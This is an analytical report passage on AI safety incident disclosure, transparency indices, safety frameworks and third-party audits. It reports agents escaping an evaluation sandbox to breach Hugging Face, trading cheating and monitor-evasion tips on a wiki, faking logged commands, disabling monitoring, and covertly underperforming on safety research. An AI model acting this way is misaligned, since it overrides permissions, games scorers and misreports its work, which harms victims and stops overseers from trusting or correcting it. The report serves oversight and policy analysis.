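According to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026), the first six cases all involved unreleased research models or training runs. The "users" were therefore presumably part of a training or test task. In the case of the 27 summaries, some instructions told the model to disregard its constraints. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, models left themselves notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data, and OpenAI found that they often followed the instructions to hide mistakes. The model that used an exposed API key had also tried to sign up for disposable email accounts.

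In two cases, models put files on the public internet. In the first, models uploaded material in October 2025 and January 2026 to get a citation or an image search result. In the second, a group of agents shared a workbook through a public hosting service in April 2026, despite instructions to use only local files. In the remaining case, models in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI.

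According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI called these reports an initial set of disclosures and cautioned that they were neither a full account of known cases nor representative of the range or severity of incidents that the framework covers. They give no rate and don't show how serious a typical case is. But the API key case and both upload cases show a pattern that a rate would hide, in which a model met an obstacle in an ordinary task and went outside its permissions to get past it. A developer could turn that pattern into a planned test.

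According to Financial Express, OpenAI discovered the 27 summaries on 9 August, the Sol case on 9 July, and at least three others, including the API key and the uploads for citations, on 25 May. It published them all on 16 September, which was 38, 69 and 114 days later, respectively. Publication deadlines can shorten these delays, but not the time a failure goes unnoticed, which was about seven months for the first upload, made the previous October.

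### The wiki incident

The wiki incident, which prompted the framework, is not among the six. For roughly two months in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents used the German site DseWiki to swap advice on cheating in the tasks OpenAI had set them. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents added about 17,000 posts to the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The Nightingale Collective's team reconstructed the deleted pages from the edit history and published its findings on 4 September.

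The researchers' evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI web addresses looked at the site. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and intervened.

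OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day. According to NDTV, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew about the activity weeks earlier, and that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the findings before publication. Gizmodo pointed out that, if Reuters' two anonymous sources were right, OpenAI already knew about the incident even though it hadn't seen the article.

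The first half of OpenAI's explanation describes a real gap in its rules. The framework has since closed that gap, at least on paper, so agents coordinating without approval would now qualify even if they had breached nothing. The second half is weaker, because if a developer leaves out an incident that resembles an earlier one, outsiders can't tell a rare accident from a recurring fault, and the published list isn't even a reliable minimum count. The resemblance also mattered here because agents using an unapproved message board went on to attack another company in July.

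### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that intruders had been in its systems. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with its full technical report on 26 August, dates the larger intrusion to 11–13 July.

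During an internal OpenAI hacking evaluation, run mainly with an unreleased research model, AI agents left the environment meant to contain them. They gained access to limited private data at Hugging Face and later to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

The August account is most useful on the warnings OpenAI missed. An agent left the first note for other agents in Artifactory on 12 May. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 4 July didn't know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board. The evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had a new board.

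OpenAI also admits that the monitors it uses to read models' chains of thought did not run on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI tested the monitors on the same incident it had used to improve them. The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. So although the breach is good evidence about the risk inside a developer's own laboratory, it is poor evidence about how the released product behaves.

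METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate account on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In it, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

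The investigators also disagreed somewhat with OpenAI about what drove the incident. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers within hours, but they reasoned that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI describes this reasoning too, though with less emphasis. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

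Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that its models had never correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. A test score would have shown these only as failures.

The METR and Redwood team found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the tampering they saw was small in scale, but the finding affects every investigation that relies on logs. The team also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts.

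OpenAI set the terms of this investigation. It limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and most of the agents' later move into OpenAI's own systems. The scope also excluded the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. The three researchers spent six days on site over three visits, and OpenAI added the last two visits after the researchers raised questions or noted gaps in the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

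Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on the companies for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigation still gave the public a more accurate account than OpenAI's alone would have.

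Neither report gives a frequency for incidents like this one across OpenAI's work. The Decoder reports that METR has since listed the access a thorough inquiry would need, including interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. METR also wants to search training data with classifiers to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

### Anthropic's disclosures

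On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These events are hard to classify as either tests or incidents, because a model in a hacking evaluation is supposed to break into systems. Actions that would earn a good score in a sealed environment become an attack when the environment is connected to real targets. Some of the responsibility therefore lies with the set-up, but how much depends on whether the models could tell that the targets were real. Readers cannot determine that from a count of three breaches.

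Anthropic later reviewed 481 million transcripts. Most incident reports don't include a total like this, which is needed to calculate a breach rate. But if most of the transcripts came from tasks in which a breach was impossible, the rate per transcript would make breaches look far rarer than they are among agents with hacking tools and a working internet connection. For assessing the risk of the next hacking evaluation, the breach rate among earlier runs with similar tools and access is more useful.

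Another Anthropic disclosure has the opposite gap. The company reported that 133 million contractor conversations had run without its biological-weapons filters, but this figure doesn't show how many produced harmful answers. Perhaps almost none of the conversations touched on biology. Still, the case exposes a weakness that testing the filters would never find, because even a filter that blocks every dangerous request in testing gives no protection when it is switched off.

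### What monitoring counts and what it misses

In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports failures in under 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. Unlike the 27 summaries, this rate can be compared with a later one if Anthropic keeps its method the same.

As with attack success rates, a failure rate depends on the unit being counted. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task, so a 0.01% failure rate per completion could affect up to 2% of tasks that take 200 completions each. The share would be lower if some tasks had several failures.

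Like an AI judge that grades attacks, a monitor can miss real failures and flag cases that aren't failures. If it catches only a tenth of all failures, 100 correctly flagged cases mean there were 1,000 failures. To correct the rate, a reader would need to know how often the monitor makes each mistake on cases that have been independently verified.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests the correction can be large. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra was quietly doing less than it could when staff used it for safety research. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. To investigate, OpenAI built pairs of technically identical coding tasks, presenting one in each pair as safety research and the other as research on AI capabilities. Astra completed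 about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety versions and 16% in the capabilities versions.

OpenAI also searched records of its employees' everyday use for cases where Astra explicitly decided, in its chain of thought, to give less help without telling the user. It found this in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. Both rates have a clear denominator, but they probably miss most of the behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as reporting that in most of the sessions that first worried its researchers, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors flagged nothing.

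The paired tasks gave a similar result. Excluding outright refusals, the gap between the two versions was 5 percentage points. It fell only to 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded runs in which Astra explicitly intended to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI further excluded every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt. A monitor that looked for such doubts might catch more cases, but it would raise many more alarms, because the doubts appeared in 7.9% of the safety-related records. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically sabotaging safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

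Monitoring can also fail because it is absent, as it was for the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring during two coding tasks in October 2026. A low rate of flagged behaviour is reassuring only if the developer also publishes what share of its models' use it monitors, including use inside the company.

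Models can also behave better in real use than in tests. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they are being assessed are more likely to obey warnings in real work than in similar test cases. Monitoring real use can therefore show that a test overstated or understated a problem.

### How long disclosure took

The interval before the public learned of an incident ranged from days to most of a year:

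| Incident | When it happened | Who found or reported it | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to get citations or search results | October 2025 and January 2026 | OpenAI, on 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months from the first upload; 114 days from discovery |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | Reported by Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | Up to about four months |
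| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Wiki moderators, then outside researchers | 4 September 2026 by the researchers; 5 September by OpenAI | Two to three months after moderators began deleting pages |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July 2026 by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Five and ten days from the start |
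| OpenAI agents weaken internal monitoring | 3 and 6 October 2026 | OpenAI | 20 October 2026 | 17 and 14 days |

OpenAI responded fastest in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had already gone public. With only five cases, this could be chance, but it fits the company's record elsewhere. NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI has also reported incidents on its own initiative, including some in which its agents hacked or interfered with US government websites.

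The October cases are an early sign that the framework has sped up disclosure. OpenAI published both within 12 business days, even counting from the day of each event. By contrast, it found Astra's underperformance on 20 August but didn't publish it until 4 November, 76 days later. It was already releasing Astra to customers by early September, so some customers used the model for about two months before they could read about the problem. OpenAI spent part of that time on experiments that made the report far more informative, but its own framework allowed it to issue an initial notice first.

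### Duties to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will require a report within 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred.

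The California definition covers four situations. Two require a death or injury, caused either by an outsider gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

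Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. He seems right about the wiki under the first three headings, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The fourth is more arguable, because the agents shared tips on hiding from human monitors and their tasks were apparently not designed to provoke deception. A regulator would still have to show that posts on an obscure wiki demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer first decides whether to report at all. Even the reports that SB 53 does require go to officials and are exempt from public records requests. The public will get an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

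Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice adds deadlines that start when a provider becomes aware of the incident. According to The Next Web, providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web concluded that the wiki fits none of the categories cleanly. Nolan also mentions a two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

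OpenAI nevertheless sent the European Commission a report on the wiki. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether European officials knew before the researchers published. In the United States, two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

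In October 2026, three federal bodies published voluntary practices that cover a broader kind of incident, in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The practices don't require anyone to report these incidents. An event can count even if nobody is hurt, so the case of agents trading tips on a dormant wiki might well qualify. A Senate bill introduced in September would set a binding 72-hour reporting deadline, but only for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers and only when a security incident poses an acute risk to national security. The bill probably wouldn't cover the wiki case.

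## What studies that score disclosure find

Readers who can't verify a developer's reports can still check what those reports leave out. Several research groups do this check across many companies. They list items a developer could disclose, called indicators, then read its documents and score each item. The best-known example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton started in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that other products can build on.

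### From an indicator to a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition, which has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

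A developer gets the point for the "risks evaluation" indicator if it tested its model's risks before release and published the results at release. IBM submitted its model's scores for seven kinds of harm on a test called ATTAQ. They ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. IBM was one of four companies out of 13 that got the point, along with AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI.

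Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its results and could correct or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

Under the indicator's wording, a developer earns the point for publishing test results, however good or bad they are. IBM would presumably have earned the same point if its model had scored 0.40 for every harm. The results Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, although they list Granite 3.3 as the IBM model they assessed.

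### Why the fall in scores is hard to read

The 13 companies in the 2025 index averaged 40.7 out of 100, compared with an average of 58 in 2024. IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The last column of this table shows how many of the ten indicators on risks and model safeguards each company satisfied:

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Risk and safeguard points, out of 10 |
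|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 7 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 1 |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0 |

Only nine of the 100 indicators are unchanged from 2024. Of the rest, 55 are new and 36 modify, split or merge old ones. Some are also stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

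The list of companies changed too, and this explains most of the fall. Nine companies appear in both editions, and judging by the published score changes, their average fell by only five or six points. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). When a company declined, the researchers could compile a report from public sources, as they did for Anthropic and Mistral. These reports scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves, partly because a company can reveal previously unpublished information in its own report, and partly because companies that decline tend to be less open anyway.

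Cases where a company stopped disclosing specific information are better evidence of declining openness than the average score. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published the categories of risk it considered for Llama 2 but published no equivalent for Llama 4.

### Risks, safeguards and impact

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of their risks in time to earn the point. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. Only IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Five companies named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risk, but Google, Meta and xAI did not.

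Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added in the later stages of training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published measurements of how well these work. No company released enough for outsiders to repeat those measurements. Comparisons of a model with and without its safeguards, like those in Anthropic's system cards, are therefore not typical of the industry.

On average, companies earned 29% of the available points for impact and 25% for usage data. "Impact" here mostly means who uses the model and in which products, so a company could get full marks without disclosing any harm. No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. This matters for safety because outsiders need those figures to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

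### Whether IBM's lead says anything about risk

Most of IBM's lead over Anthropic has little to do with safety. IBM earned all 34 points for training data, computing power and other inputs, while Anthropic earned at most three. That gap accounts for at least 31 points of IBM's 49-point lead. On risks and safeguards, IBM earned nine points and Anthropic seven. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored twice as high as OpenAI overall but earned fewer points on risks and safeguards.

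Even a large lead on those ten indicators wouldn't show that IBM's models are safer. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is small by the standards of frontier developers. A small model is probably less able to help someone carry out a cyberattack, so IBM's may well pose less catastrophic risk than Anthropic's, but that would be true even if IBM had scored 14.

Wan and colleagues describe the index as a measure of transparency, which they value because it can help with other goals, such as reducing harm. They attribute the differences in scores mainly to how much each company prioritizes openness and how much effort it puts into its answers. They also point to customers, since the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's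 risks when they build on it, so they have more reason to ask for information. This fits Milgrom's argument that sellers disclose information when buyers notice its absence, although Amazon, one of the four business sellers, scored only 39.

The index can also lead companies to publish more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models' weights had published nothing about how they were doing so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers had asked.

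### Safety topics that model cards omit

The *AI Transparency Atlas* also covers many smaller developers. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards from the Hugging Face repository. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs. Some omissions may be harmless, because the sample included models of many types and sizes, and a small specialised model may need little safety testing.

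The researchers separately scored 50 models automatically. A program searched for public documents on each topic, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Each topic was worth four points per model, or 200 in all. The models lost the most points on deception (148, or 74%), hallucinations (124, or 62%) and child safety (116, or 58%).

The same exercise gave xAI about 80%, but the Stanford-led index gave it 14 out of 100. Different weights can't explain much of this gap, because Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation, and xAI earned nothing for risks and safeguards in the Stanford-led index.

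Timing may explain some of the difference, because Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3 before xAI published its Grok 4.1 card. The standards also differ. The automated system can count material from any public source it finds, while the "risks evaluation" indicator requires results at the time of release.

Automated scoring may also be too generous. Wan and colleagues found that an AI agent used as a research assistant often turned up information their team had missed, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to filter out. A vote among three language models would not remove such errors if all three made the same mistake.

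### What safety frameworks commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the promises about future conduct in 12 companies' safety frameworks. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, and "we may" earns less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect impossible standards.

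One criterion is whether a company sets measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. So when a system card reports that 3% of attacks succeeded, readers usually can't tell whether the developer would have held the model back if 10% had succeeded.

Companies' scores for transparency of evaluation results were among the most varied, ranging from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to sharing summaries of its evaluations with the public and its staff, and to notifying the government if a model needed stronger protections. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%.

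Stelling and colleagues warn that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well even if it set a clearly defined danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or broke its promise. xAI scored 75% for committing to publish risk information, but it had released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising to share evaluation results. Conversely, a careful company that writes little down would score badly.

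The choice of documents also affects the ranking. SaferAI's study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas a broader assessment by the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its study. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every score.

### Weakened commitments

In July 2026, several news outlets covering the AI Safety Index reported that leading developers had retreated from their safety promises. The Future of Life Institute, an American think-tank, publishes the index every six months. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public data and information from the companies, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

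WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the evaluators wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts". *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026) reports that all four had recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. The institute feared that this would pressure other companies to lower their standards too.

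Expert graders can mark down a weak promise, which a count of disclosures can't do, but it is harder for outsiders to check why a company got a C+ than to check that an item is missing. The grades may also partly reflect cooperation, since xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, objected that the criteria did not suit its approach to developing models. The institute also has a position in the debate, as its president, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary promises are not enough.

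Stelling and colleagues provide some independent support for the finding:

- Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally from the February 2026 version of its policy. Their scores are for the previous version.
- Google DeepMind replaced a threshold that gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example with one that refers only to "substantially accelerating" it. It also began to allow increases in risk that are small relative to competitors' models.
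- OpenAI dropped an earlier commitment to a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk, although this was not a red line.

The study found no revision by Meta during the study period, so it can't confirm or refute that part of the claim. It did find weaker language at xAI, which is not among the four companies in the press reports. In February 2025, xAI had committed to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the testing commitment and changed the notification commitment to "we may notify".

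A company may have weakened its document because it found that an old threshold was badly chosen, or because it wanted to reduce its legal risk, so a weaker document doesn't prove that the company has become less careful. Anthropic explained its change at length, which lets readers judge its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

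### Whether outside testers can publish freely

All 12 companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic scored highest on transparency of evaluation results, but its framework included no such commitment.

The zeros don't show that any company has suppressed a report. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and a developer could give a tester some of this freedom case by case, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation. Without a standing commitment, each tester has to negotiate these terms with the company whose models it wants to examine.

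## How outside reviews and audits differ from company reports

The terms an outsider negotiates with a developer limit what the outsider can conclude. A tester with three days and no documents can report how a model behaved in a few scenarios. A reviewer who spends two months with a developer's unredacted risk report can judge whether its argument holds up. This table compares a company's own report with three arrangements that involve outsiders:

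| | Company report | External testing | Outside review of the company's argument | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The developer | The developer and the tester, by negotiation | Mostly the developer, which writes the report under review | The auditor, who can widen it if problems appear |
| What access outsiders get | Only what the developer publishes | Usually the model's outputs, often for days | The unredacted report, some internal documents, answers to questions | Documents, staff and systems, in proportion to the confidence sought |
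| Which criteria apply | The developer's own | The tester's own | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions | Outside standards, the law and the developer's own commitments |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer, a government or a donor | No settled rule | Often the audited company, though some proposals would change this |
| Who controls publication | The developer | Often the developer, though some testers publish separately | The reviewer, but the developer may keep a veto | The auditor, after the developer has corrected errors and protected secrets |
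| What follows from a bad finding | Whatever the developer decides | The developer may fix the problem | The developer may revise its report | A critical or qualified conclusion; penalties only if a law or contract provides them |

The last column describes a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep access to non-public information. According to the paper, no audits of the most capable AI yet meet this definition. Most of what developers publish belongs in the first two columns, including Anthropic's Opus 5 card, which relies mostly on in-house tests.

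Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would still be needed if AI developers published more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors solve the same problem by reading a company's private accounts and publishing only their conclusion.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the developer's overall risk. A developer has many models at once, including unreleased ones with broader permissions than the public product. The Hugging Face breach came mainly from an unreleased model, so an audit of ChatGPT alone could have missed the danger. An audit can also go out of date when the developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool, even if the model itself stays the same.

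### How much evaluators can see

"Access" can mean three things, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels:

- **AL1** gives black-box access and minimal information. Evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. This might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
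- **AL2** gives grey-box access and substantial information. Evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities.
- **AL3** gives white-box access and comprehensive information. Evaluators can inspect the model's internal activity in full and retrain it for their tests. This might suit a model with a step change in capabilities, or one whose release depends on the result.

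Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous capability that exists. If a model gives a poor answer to a question about pathogens, evaluators with only black-box access may struggle to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Evaluators who can retrain the model to stop refusing have a better chance of finding out. More time and information also reduce false positives, because evaluators can recheck a surprising result before they report it.

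Outside evaluators often have very little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gooding's post for the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but at its two highest reasoning settings, 41.1% and 50.6% of samples included a statement that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, its results were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. A reader who learns only that Apollo tested the model might assume that they were.

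The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify how much. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues interpret as AL1, AL2 and AL3. A developer could sign the code and still dispute that interpretation.

### What an auditor could conclude

Access levels describe what evaluators can see. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how much confidence an audit justifies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

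| Level | Length and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | Standard tests of one system found no evidence of a particular danger | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
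| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

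Anthropic's claim that no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor could spend a few weeks attacking the model and report whether anything worked, but would largely take Anthropic's word about the 129 scenarios. An AAL-2 auditor could rerun some of them, look for unfavourable results Anthropic had left out, and check that customers get the same model. An AAL-3 auditor would also know about Anthropic's other agents, including those used only internally. AAL-4 would matter if someone suspected the company of secretly running a version without the safeguards.

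Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first examples. Most outside evaluators do not reach that level because they have only the same access as ordinary users. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in shared methods and ways to protect secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The paper estimates that they could be feasible by early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments start soon.

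Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Large developers could easily afford $1 million, so cost alone doesn't explain why AAL-2 audits aren't routine. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could be paid to do these audits, including Apollo and the testing company UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the demand for them.

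### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR review three of its arguments that catastrophic risk from its models is very low. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and so speed up the development of dangerous technology.

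For the 2025 review, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to make its chain of thought look harmless. Such training could teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

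Outsiders reading only the published report could hardly have prompted that correction. But METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, but each time found some of the supporting argument too weak. Its most persistent concern about the sabotage reports was that a model might behave well in alignment tests because it recognises them as tests. In the March review, METR also pointed to bad behaviour that the alignment assessment had not caught. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models the same way. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's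 claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

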